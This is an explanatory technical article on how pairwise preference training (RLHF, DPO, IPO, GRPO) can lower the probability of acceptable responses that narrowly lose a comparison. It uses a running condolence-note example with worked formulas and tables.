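# Penalizing acceptable behavior because it lost a pairwise comparison

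## Pairwise comparisons and how models are trained on them

Preference training is the stage of building a chatbot in which developers adjust a language model according to judgments about which of its responses are better. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually a round of fine-tuning on example answers. The judgments are most often pairwise comparisons, in which a judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. The judge may be a paid annotator, a user of the product or another AI model. Training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like the chosen one and, under many methods, less likely to produce responses like the other.

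Suppose someone asks for a short condolence note to a colleague whose father has died. One response expresses sorrow in three plain sentences and tells the colleague not to worry about replying. The other is longer, recalls a story the colleague once told about her father, and offers to cover her meetings next week. A considerate person could send either. The judge has to pick one and picks the longer note. The dataset gains one row with the prompt, the longer note under "chosen" and the shorter note under "rejected".

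The comparison would have produced the same kind of row if the short note had been cruel, or if both notes had offered congratulations and the longer one had just been more polite. The row also doesn't show whether the judge decided at a glance or hesitated for a minute. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often not correct in any global sense. It is better than the alternatives shown, but all the responses to a prompt may be correct, or all may be incorrect.

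Papers call the two responses chosen and rejected, or winning and losing. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses both pairs of terms interchangeably. "Winner" and "loser" are better here, because "rejected" suggests that the judge found the response unacceptable, which the judge may not have done. An *acceptable loser*, such as the short condolence note, is a losing response that a reasonable judge would accept as a good answer if they saw it alone. This definition relies on *absolute quality*, which is how good a response is by a standard that does not depend on the other response.

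Many responses that lose a pairwise comparison are unacceptable. For mathematics problems, Lambert notes, developers can automatically pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, so the loser is bad by construction. When a request leaves room for taste, though, the loser may be acceptable. Lambert illustrates style with a user panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practice, sleep and stop overthinking, and a warmer one gives similar advice with some sympathy. Whichever reply lost, many people would have been happy to receive it.

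Some of the missing information is collected but discarded before training. In early work at the AI company Anthropic, judges marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly favoring one response to strongly favoring the other. Lambert reports that the answer was then reduced to a binary signal. Builders of other datasets start from separate ratings, taking the highest-rated response to a prompt as the winner and a random lower-rated one as the loser. On a five-point scale where 4 means correct, clear and useful, a response rated 4 can be labeled the loser because another response got a 5.

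### Why developers collect comparisons

Developers ask for comparisons rather than scores, even though a comparison omits a lot, mainly because people compare more consistently than they score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on human judgments of short video clips. They chose comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Their judges could also mark two clips as equally good, an option that many later datasets lack. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave tasks to online workers and found that comparisons were less noisy and typically faster to collect, but that each one typically carried less information. Which format gives the better estimate therefore depends on how noisy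 the comparisons are.

Pairwise comparisons are also useful for open-ended requests. Such a request may have many acceptable answers, as Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence*. A rater who could not write the ideal answer can often still tell which of two is safer or more helpful, but may have no idea whether a response deserves a 7.3 or an 8.1.

AI judges also agree more when they compare responses than when they score them separately. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), the verdicts of two AI judges correlated at 0.71 when they compared responses directly, but at only 0.36 when they scored each response separately on the traits under study. Their separate scores for quality correlated at 0.59 among responses from a single model. This suggests that separate scores for quality can still be fairly reliable, which matters for any remedy based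 on absolute quality.

### From comparisons to a reward

To learn from comparisons, developers need an assumption about how judges produce them. The usual choice is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a hidden score and assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

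$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the judge prefers $y_1$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game.

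The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the prediction. Scores of 9 and 8 for the two condolence notes predict the same judgments as scores of −8 and −9. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that shifting the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The comparisons can therefore place the short note one point below the long one, but they cannot determine what score counts as good. Developers often set the average score to zero by convention. A response with a negative score is then below average, but not necessarily bad.

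Developers use this assumption to train a *reward model*, which is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the estimated score. They train it to minimize the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$ over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ is the loser. This quantity, the *loss*, shrinks as the winner's score rises relative to the loser's, and it depends only on the difference between the two scores, not on the loser's score alone.

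In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the reward model then guides the language model. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left unchecked, this process can drift toward strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the *reference model*, which is the language model as it stood before preference training:

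$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The symbol $\theta$ denotes the adjustable parameters of the model being trained, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that this model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model's probability for the same response is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts and over the responses that the model being trained writes to them. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and *beta* ($\beta$) sets how heavily that difference is penalized, so a smaller beta allows larger changes. Rafailov and colleagues write that the penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and helps preserve variety by preventing a collapse onto single high-reward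 answers.

In this arrangement, the short condolence note affects the language model only indirectly, by helping to set the reward model's scores. If the language model later writes something similar, the reward model could give it quite a high score.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to leave out the separate reward model. For any reward, there is a known formula for the language model that best trades that reward against the penalty. Solving the formula for the reward expresses it in terms of the model's own probabilities:

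$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

A further term depends only on the prompt, and it cancels when one subtracts the loser's reward from the winner's. The quantity $\hat r_\theta$ is the *implicit reward*. It is zero for a response whose probability has not changed since training began, positive for one that has become likelier and negative for one that has become rarer. Substituting it into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss for *direct preference optimization* (DPO):

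$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x_i, w_i) - \hat r_\theta(x_i, l_i)\big)$$

$N$ is the number of comparisons in the dataset, and $x_i$, $w_i$ and $l_i$ are the prompt, the winner and the loser in comparison $i$. The difference inside the brackets equals beta times how much the winner's log-probability has risen relative to the loser's since training began. Training needs only the pairs and the two sets of probabilities, with no scoring model or fresh responses, which largely explains the method's popularity.

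Rafailov and colleagues break each training update into a part that raises the winner's probability and a part that lowers the loser's. Both parts share a weight that is larger when the implicit rewards rank the pair the wrong way round. The weight depends on how the model currently ranks the two responses, not on whether the loser was a good answer or how narrowly it lost. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that existing methods use one fixed beta for the whole dataset and so treat every judgment as equally decisive, so a judge's arbitrary choice between two condolence notes counts as much as a firm choice of a note over an insult.

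### Three ways for the gap to grow

The DPO loss falls whenever the winning response's probability rises relative to the losing response's, with each measured against its starting value. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) stress in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* that a loss based on the gap between two responses doesn't specify how each response's probability should change. The gap can widen because the winner's probability rises and the loser's falls, because both rise but the winner's rises more, or because both fall but the loser's falls more.

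Whole responses have tiny probabilities, so it is easier to work with their natural logarithms. In an invented example, both condolence notes start at a log-probability of −50, and training opens a gap of 4 between them.

| Outcome | Winner | Loser | Change in the winner | Change in the loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner up, loser down | −48 | −52 | 7.4 times likelier | 7.4 times rarer |
| Both up | −45 | −49 | 148 times likelier | 2.7 times likelier |
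| Both down | −55 | −59 | 148 times rarer | 8,100 times rarer |

With beta at 0.1, the loss on this pair drops from 0.69 to 0.51 in every row of the table. The outcomes are equally good by this measure, although a user asking for condolence notes would see very different responses. If both notes become less likely, the lost probability must go to other responses, which may be better or worse than either note. A fall in the winner's probability while its lead over the loser grows is called *likelihood displacement*.

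The outcome a developer should want depends on what the losing response was. Yuan and colleagues are particularly concerned about an unsafe losing response becoming more likely and an ideal winning response becoming less likely. They also grant that the desired behavior is sometimes unclear, for instance when both responses come from a model still in training. A pair of sound condolence notes gets the same label as a sound note and an insult, but a rise in the probability of both responses would be welcome in the first case and a failure in the second.

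So does training penalize acceptable behavior because it lost a comparison? The question runs together three claims, which can be true or false separately.

A pairwise label records only the order of two responses, so it doesn't show that the loser is bad. Words like "loser" and "rejected" make it easy to assume otherwise, and sometimes a method's design builds in the same assumption. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) has the subtitle "Suppress the Loser, Preserve the Winner", which makes suppression a goal regardless of the loser's merits. *SLIME* (2026) objects that standard preference training often treats rejected responses simply as negatives to minimize, though they are often fluent and partly correct.

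A separate claim is that the training objective treats the loser as bad. This is a mathematical claim, and whether it is true can depend on the objective. A reward model can fit the judge's choice while giving both condolence notes high scores. Lowering the loser's probability while holding the winner's fixed always reduces the DPO loss, but how low the loser's probability should end up also depends on beta and on how often judges would prefer each note if many of them compared the same pair.

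Finally, only measurement can settle whether training makes the loser rarer. The "both up" row shows how a loser can become more likely even when the objective contains a downward push on it. A note can also become rarer without a downward push on it, because a language model uses the same parameters for all its responses. An update aimed at one note therefore also changes the probability of similar notes, including ones no judge saw.

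If most people prefer the longer condolence note, a model that writes it somewhat more often, and the short one somewhat less, is doing what its developers wanted, so even a confirmed fall in how often it writes the short note would not be harmful in itself. The worry is that good short notes may become so rare that someone who would have preferred one almost never gets it, or that the model may learn to avoid whatever the short note had in common with other good answers, such as brevity, and then write at length where a sentence would do.

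## What the training objectives ask for when the loser is acceptable

To find out whether a training objective treats an acceptable loser as a bad response, one can set training aside and look at the objective's optimum, meaning the model that would do best on it if training worked perfectly. For reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the reference model, this ideal model has an exact formula:

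$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A response's ideal probability is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score and divided by $Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ is the sum of these products over all possible responses, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Because the formula divides the score by beta, a small beta magnifies small differences in score.

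### The constant that comparisons leave open

Adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes neither the predicted judgments nor the ideal model. In the ideal model, the extra factor $e^{10/\beta}$ appears in both the product and $Z(x)$, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues also prove this, and they describe the inability to determine the constant from comparisons as a well-known under-specification problem.

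Collecting more comparisons doesn't determine the constant. If judges also compare the two condolence notes with an insult, both notes will score higher than the insult, but adding the same number to all three scores would fit the comparisons equally well. To set the constant, someone has to judge how good at least one of the responses is.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) make the loss of information precise in *KTO*. They define a response's value to a person as $\sigma(\beta(r - z_0))$, where $z_0$ is a fixed point that separates gains from losses. They prove that two sets of scores can predict the same judgments and lead to the same ideal model while implying different values. With $\beta = 1$ and $z_0 = 0$, two responses that score 9 and 8 have values of 0.9999 and 0.9997 and would please almost anyone, while two that score −8 and −9 have values of 0.0003 and 0.0001 and would please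 almost no one.

None of this means the short condolence note is unacceptable. The formula uses only the differences between scores, and a small difference could in principle result in a very small penalty for the short note. The size of the penalty depends on beta and on how many judges compared the pair.

### The optimum with many judges per pair

Suppose a great many people compare the two notes and a fraction $p$ of them prefer the long one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds $p/(1-p)$ equal $e$ raised to the difference in scores. Putting that into the formula for the ideal model gives

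$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the two notes start out equally likely, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds of the long note over the short one are $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$. If 55% of judges prefer the long note, then, counting only those two notes, the ideal model writes the long one 55% of the time when beta is 1. Lowering beta to 0.1 raises the 55-to-45 odds to the tenth power, which increases the long note's share to 88%. A beta of 0.01 raises them to the hundredth power, and the model writes the short note about twice in a billion tries.

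DPO has the same optimum when every pair has many labels. The short note wins in 45% of the labels. Those labels raise its probability, the rest lower it, and the two effects balance at exactly the odds above. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that the two methods share an optimum whenever the Bradley-Terry model describes the judges correctly.

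In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) state the result as a proposition about majorities. If a population prefers one of two responses with probability $p$, the ideal model under either method gives that response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$. They report that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises $p$ to a power between 10 and 100. The table applies the formula to two responses that start out equally likely.

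| Judges' split | Loser's share, beta 1 | Loser's share, beta 0.1 | Loser's share, beta 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55 to 45 | 45% | 12% | 1 in 519 million |
| 60 to 40 | 40% | 1.7% | 1 in 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| 80 to 20 | 20% | 1 in a million | 1 in 10<sup>60</sup> |

When beta is small, the ideal model splits its choices evenly between two responses only if people's preferences are exactly tied. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms between which a writer has no strong preference. People would choose each word about half the time, but the ideal model would pick one of them almost every time. In another of their examples, 60% of the preferred attempts at a hard geometry problem use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. At a beta of 0.1, the model would try coordinates less than 2% of the time, even on problems that only coordinates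 can solve.

This sharpening has some merit, because judges make mistakes and a model that reproduced their votes in proportion would reproduce the mistakes too. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in a widely used Anthropic dataset, and they grant that much of it is probably random error. If so, leaning toward the majority works like taking a vote. This defense is good when one answer is correct and some judges missed it, but it is weaker for the condolence notes, where the 45% who chose the short one may not have made a mistake.

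A losing response can become less common relative to the winner and still appear more often than before, because its frequency also depends on the other responses. Suppose the reference model writes the long note 10% of the time, the short note 10% of the time and something tactless the other 80%. Judges split 55 to 45 between the notes, and about 95% of them prefer the short note to a tactless reply. With beta at 0.1, the ideal model writes the long note 88% of the time and the short note 12%. The short note becomes slightly more common because the tactless replies almost disappear and the two notes divide their share.

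In general, a response gains probability when its score is above $\beta \log Z(x)$. This threshold depends on what else the reference model tends to write, not on any standard of quality. In the example, it is just below the short note's score. If the reference model had already written only the two notes, each half the time, the same judges and the same beta would have cut the short note from 50% to 12%. Acceptable losers therefore lose the most probability when the model is already good, because there are no bad responses left to lose it instead.

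### One label per pair

Datasets usually contain only one annotation for each pair, or at most a few, according to Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. When the short note loses its only comparison, no label favors it, so nothing in the loss pushes its probability back up.

The DPO loss on such a pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$, where $m$ is how far training has moved the log-odds between winner and loser from their starting value. The loss keeps falling as $m$ grows, so it has no minimum at any finite $m$. The quantity $\sigma(\beta m)$ is the trained model's confidence in its prediction of the judge's choice. This table shows what different levels of confidence require at a beta of 0.1, for two responses of 200 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word).

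| Confidence in the label | Loss | Change in the odds | Change per token position, if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.60 | 7.4 times | 1% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 3.5 billion times | 12% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 9 × 10<sup>19</sup> times | 26% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 10<sup>30</sup> times | 41% |

As the last column shows, training can reach a factor of 3.5 billion through small changes to each token. Log-probabilities add up over a response, so a 12% shift in the relative odds at each of 200 positions is enough. If training splits this shift equally between the two responses, each token of the winner becomes about 6% likelier and each token of the loser about 5% less likely. Alternatively, the relative odds could change ninefold at each of ten decisive words while the rest of both responses stayed the same.

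Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues first argued that if one response always beats another, the Bradley-Terry model can fit the data only with an infinite difference in scores, and the ideal model then gives the loser a probability of zero at every setting of beta. They add that a small sample can make an uncertain preference look certain, since a response that 80% of people prefer may easily win every comparison in the data. With one label per pair, the preferred response always wins every comparison. Three labels only partly solve this, because three independent judges would still all agree 52% of the time on an 80 to 20 preference, and 26% of the time on the 55 to 45 split between the condolence notes.

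They also tested the argument in a small experiment with three possible responses instead of a language model. The dataset contained one comparison of each pair, in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all the probability on A at every beta they tried. Their analysis of responses that never win in the dataset matters more for acceptable losers. DPO drives the probability of these responses toward zero, and they expect such responses to be much more common in real data than ones that beat all the others. When there are vastly more possible responses than comparisons, many responses appear once or not at all, so a good response can lose its only comparison and have its probability driven toward zero.

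Fisch and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model can set the probability of every response independently. Training to the optimum then widens the gap in every pair without limit, for any beta above zero. A larger beta can slow this widening but doesn't prevent it. They also show that in every model that reaches the optimum, the losers have a combined probability of practically zero, while the winners need only some probability, however small. A model could therefore satisfy the objective perfectly while almost never writing a winning response, putting nearly all its probability on text that no judge ever saw.

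How much of this applies to real training is debatable. A language model doesn't set the probability of each response independently. If the data contain a hundred comparisons of short and long notes, and the short note won 45 of them, a model that cannot tell those hundred apart will settle near the many-judge optimum. Fisch and colleagues reply that a model with billions of parameters has more than enough capacity to tell them apart. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that developers can also stop training early. It seems fair to read the theorem as showing the direction in which the loss always pushes when a pair has one label, not as a forecast of where a real training run ends up.

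Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model is less exposed to this problem. In theory, a reward model trained on single labels should also give infinite scores, but in practice it underfits the labels, partly because developers limit how closely it fits them. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think this underfitting is crucial, and that DPO loses its protection by omitting the reward model. Fisch and colleagues restore the protection through distillation. They first train a reward model, then train the language model so that its implicit rewards differ by the same finite amount as the reward model's scores.

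To test this, they trained models to summarize online posts, using data in which the longer summary won anywhere from 20% to 80% of the time. Distillation did about as well as DPO on data without a length bias and significantly better on biased data, particularly in a version that hedges against errors in the reward model. They measured the average quality of the summaries, so the test doesn't show what happened to acceptable summaries that lost. Distillation also doesn't fix the earlier problem. If the reward model's scores for the two notes differ by 0.2, as a 55 to 45 split implies, a beta of 0.1 still turns that into 88 to 12.

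Identity preference optimization (IPO), the remedy that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose, raises the log-odds of the winner over the loser by a finite target, $1/(2\beta)$, and no further. Two responses that start out equally likely end at 62 to 38 when beta is 1, and at 99.3 to 0.7 when beta is 0.1. The loser keeps some probability, and more of it when beta is larger. But the target is the same for every pair that has only one label, so an acceptable condolence note that narrowly lost is penalized as much as an insult.

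A well-chosen dataset could also protect acceptable responses, by letting them win as well as lose. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, assume that the winners come from the reference model and ask where the losers should come from if DPO is to arrive at a given target model $\pi^*$. Their answer is

$$\pi_l(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

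When the target leaves a response's probability unchanged, the factor in brackets is 1. If the target makes the response a thousand times rarer, the factor is still only 2 at a beta of 0.1. In ideal data, the response's ratio of losses to wins would therefore be only twice that of a response whose probability should stay the same. A dataset in which the short note appears once, as a loser, is far from this ideal.

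### Scoring responses against their group's average

The same issue arises in reinforcement learning when an algorithm scores responses relative to one another. A popular example is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. The language model writes a group of responses to each prompt, 16 in their experiments, and a reward model scores them. Each response's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average. The original version of GRPO also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how widely they vary. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

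Suppose four responses would all satisfy the user and receive rewards of 8.8, 8.9, 9.0 and 9.1. The table compares them with a group that ranges from terrible to excellent and a group that a program has marked only as passing.

| Rewards | Minus the average | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8, 8.9, 9.0, 9.1 | −0.15, −0.05, 0.05, 0.15 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 1, 4, 7, 10 | −4.5, −1.5, 1.5, 4.5 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
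| 1, 1, 1, 1 (all pass) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | No push |

Training pushes down two good responses in the first group, and dividing by the standard deviation makes that push as strong as the one on the two worst responses in the second group. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores, but they do contain information about the distances between them, which the division also removes. Baldo and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so in their version the push on the response that scored 8.8 is a thirtieth as strong as the push on the response that scored 1.

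Responses that score below the current average would lose probability even if the average weren't subtracted, because probabilities must add up to one and any method that raises the expected reward has to take probability from those responses. With no penalty for leaving the reference model, the 9.1 response would end up with all the probability. If the four responses start out equally likely and the penalty has a beta of 0.1, the ideal model gives them 3%, 9%, 24% and 64% in order of reward. Even the 9.0 response falls slightly from its initial 25%, although its advantage is positive at the start. Dividing the rewards by their initial standard deviation of 0.11 has the same effect on this optimum as making beta nine times smaller, which raises the best response's share above 99.9%.

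Training doesn't penalize any response in the group that passed. The formula for the advantage is the same, but the rewards come from an absolute standard that all four responses meet. Such a standard is available when a program can check the answer, and a program can't easily check a condolence note.

Small or harmless differences can grow large over a training run. When Baldo and colleagues trained a model for clinical counseling on the reward model's scores alone, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. They remark that this opening is harmless in one reply but not when most replies use it. Their result doesn't show how much lower the reward model scored other openings, so some of the shift may reflect a strong preference rather than a slight one.

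### Whether the ideal model must favor the winner

So far the argument has assumed that DPO and reinforcement learning reach the same optimum, at least when there are many labels. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They argue that the derivation of DPO relies on a hidden assumption that the optimal model for reinforcement learning gives the winner a higher probability than the loser. If they are right, the two methods have different optima whenever the reference model gives the loser too high a probability.

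They start from the formula for the ideal model, written for the log-odds between winner and loser:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)} + \frac{r(y_w) - r(y_l)}{\beta}$$

The last term is positive when people prefer the winner, but the term before it can be negative enough to keep the total below zero. The ideal model is then still more likely to produce the loser. For instance, suppose the short condolence note starts out 100 times as likely as the long one, judges prefer the long one 55 to 45, and beta is 0.1. The preference raises the long note's likelihood relative to the short one by a factor of 7.4, so the ideal model still writes the short note about 13 times as often. Yang and colleagues say that DPO and reinforcement learning are equivalent only if the dataset contains no such pair.

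The algebra doesn't require that condition. Substituting the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry model yields DPO whether the ideal model favors the winner or the loser. A higher reward for the winner means only that the odds should move toward the winner from where they began, not that the winner must end up more likely than the loser. Yang and colleagues concede in their appendix that the substitution holds either way, but say they need the assumption for the two objectives to be equivalent.

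The example can test this too. With many labels, 55% of them for the long note, the DPO loss is lowest when the odds have shifted toward the long note by a factor of 7.4, wherever they started. The short note is then still 13 times as likely as the long one, exactly as in reinforcement learning, even though the supposed condition fails. With one label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and DPO departs from the reinforcement learning optimum. It would do so even if the notes had started out equally likely, which would satisfy the condition. Whether the two methods agree in this example therefore depends on the number of labels, not on the reference model's initial preference.

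Yang and colleagues reach their conclusion by changing the loss halfway through the proof. To show that the methods agree when the condition holds, they use the preferences of the whole population. To show that the methods disagree when it fails, they take the ideal model, slightly widen the gap in one pair and observe that the loss for a single label goes down. That loss would also go down if the condition held. Ethayarajh and colleagues had already derived the same inequality but drew a more modest conclusion. In their theorem, the inequality determines when the ideal DPO model gives more probability to the response that the minority prefers. The ideal model for reinforcement learning does so under the same circumstances, which supports the equivalence.

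The remaining part of the argument is a useful warning that a falling DPO loss doesn't guarantee that the model has come to prefer the winner. That is a serious problem for the developer if the loser is an insult, but if the loser is the short note, the model is still likely to give a good response because the reference model was.

The remedy in the same paper, constrained preference optimization (CPO), would remove that protection. It adds a margin to the DPO loss which, if large enough, guarantees that every winner ends up more probable than its loser. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard test against 28.9% for DPO. When Yang and colleagues started from a reference model that they had deliberately misaligned, CPO had a larger lead on another test, 27.6% against 17.2%. These results show that the margin can help, but not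 that the equivalence fails without it.

The guarantee is especially demanding when the responses differ in length. Suppose tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5, so a long note of 200 tokens starts at −100 and a short one of 60 tokens starts at −30. With beta at 0.1, the ideal model for reinforcement learning would make the long note more probable than the short one only if its reward were more than 7 higher, which corresponds to 99.9% of judges preferring it. A model can write long notes most of the time even if each one is less probable than the short note, because there are far more possible long notes than short ones. With a large enough margin, CPO would make this long note more probable than the short one because a single judge chose it.

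## How probability moves during training

In practice, training starts from the reference model, takes a limited number of small steps and usually stops well before reaching an optimum. How the probability of the short condolence note changes during training depends on those steps.

Each step shifts the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, write out the gradient of the DPO loss. For a single pair, a step follows its negative:

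$$-\nabla_\theta L = \beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is a list with one number per parameter, and moving the parameters along it raises the log-probability of $y$ as fast as possible. A DPO step adds the winner's gradient and subtracts the loser's, with the same weight on both. The $\sigma$ factor in that weight equals one minus the model's confidence in the judge's choice. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes that this factor starts at one half for every pair. It drops to 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.01 at 99%, but never reaches zero.

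### Why the loser is easier to move

Giving the preferred and rejected responses equal weight in training doesn't change their probabilities equally. *BPO* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains this intuitively. To make a response more likely, a model has to raise the probability of that response's own words, but it can make a response less likely by raising the probability of almost any other words.

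The way a model computes probabilities can also make the loser's probability fall by a larger proportion than the winner's rises. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the winner's next token has a probability of 90% and the loser's has 1%. Raising the winner's logit by 0.1 increases its token's probability by about 1% in relative terms, while lowering the loser's by 0.1 reduces its token's probability by about 9%. Developers often fine-tune a model on the winners before preference training, which makes this imbalance more common.

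The loss does not correct the imbalance, because pushing the loser's probability toward zero is enough to minimize the loss. Cho and colleagues illustrate this with a reference model that gives the winner 40% and the loser 10%. The table adds two invented models that training might produce from that reference model.

| Model | Winner | Loser | Everything else | DPO loss, beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
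| Reference | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Mostly raises the winner | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.62 |
| Mostly lowers the loser | 20% | 0.1% | 79.9% | 0.52 |

The last model has the lowest loss, even though it writes the winner half as often as before and gives most of its probability to responses outside the pair. To test whether this happens in practice, Cho and colleagues trained Qwen 0.5B, a small open model, on 1% of a public preference dataset for 100 passes. The log-probabilities of both responses fell, the loser's faster, and their combined probability also fell. Training usually repeats data far less than this, so the run is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

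Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe three stages of the same process: the loser's probability drops drastically, training degrades into suppressing losers, and probability disperses to responses that appear in no comparison. Their explanation starts from how the loss responds to each probability:

$$\frac{\partial L/\partial \pi_\theta(y_l)}{\partial L/\partial \pi_\theta(y_w)} = -\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}$$

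If the losing response is ten times less likely than the winning one, an absolute change in the loser's probability affects the DPO loss ten times as much as the same change in the winner's. As the loser's probability approaches zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to it grows without limit, while the derivative with respect to the winner's probability approaches zero. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually loses its ability to steer the winner's probability.

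This derivation exaggerates the problem because training adjusts parameters, not probabilities. A parameter's effect on a probability is proportional to that probability, so the loser's growing derivative and shrinking probability cancel, leaving the equal weights in the DPO gradient. The same confusion affects the paper's claim that reward models escape the problem because the derivatives for the two scores are equal and opposite. DPO's derivatives with respect to the implicit rewards are also equal and opposite. Reward models differ because they can lower both scores without changing how they rank responses, whereas when a language model lowers both probabilities, other responses must become more likely.

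The simulation by Yan and colleagues shows the three stages. It used a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the comparisons. The winning responses first became more likely and later fell, while the unseen responses gained probability. The effects were mildest when winners and losers both started out fairly likely, as they would if the model had written them. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation amplifies the effects, because it revisits the same data hundreds of times while real DPO training typically makes one pass.

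### When the winner falls too

The long and short condolence notes share parameters, so a step that lowers the short one also affects the long one. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ stand for the gradients of the winner's and loser's log-probabilities. For a small DPO step on one pair, Yuan and colleagues' analysis, which they call gradient entanglement, gives

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) \propto \|s_w\|^2 - \langle s_w, s_l\rangle, \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l) \propto \langle s_w, s_l\rangle - \|s_l\|^2$$

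Here $\|s_w\|$ is the length of the winner's gradient. The inner product $\langle s_w, s_l\rangle$ is large and positive when the same parameter changes would make both responses more likely. The winner's own gradient raises its probability, while overlap with the loser's gradient lowers it.

*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* turns this into a test of when the winner can hold steady or rise while the loser falls. Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. If $\rho$ is positive, the condition for DPO reduces to

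$$\rho \;\le\; \frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}$$

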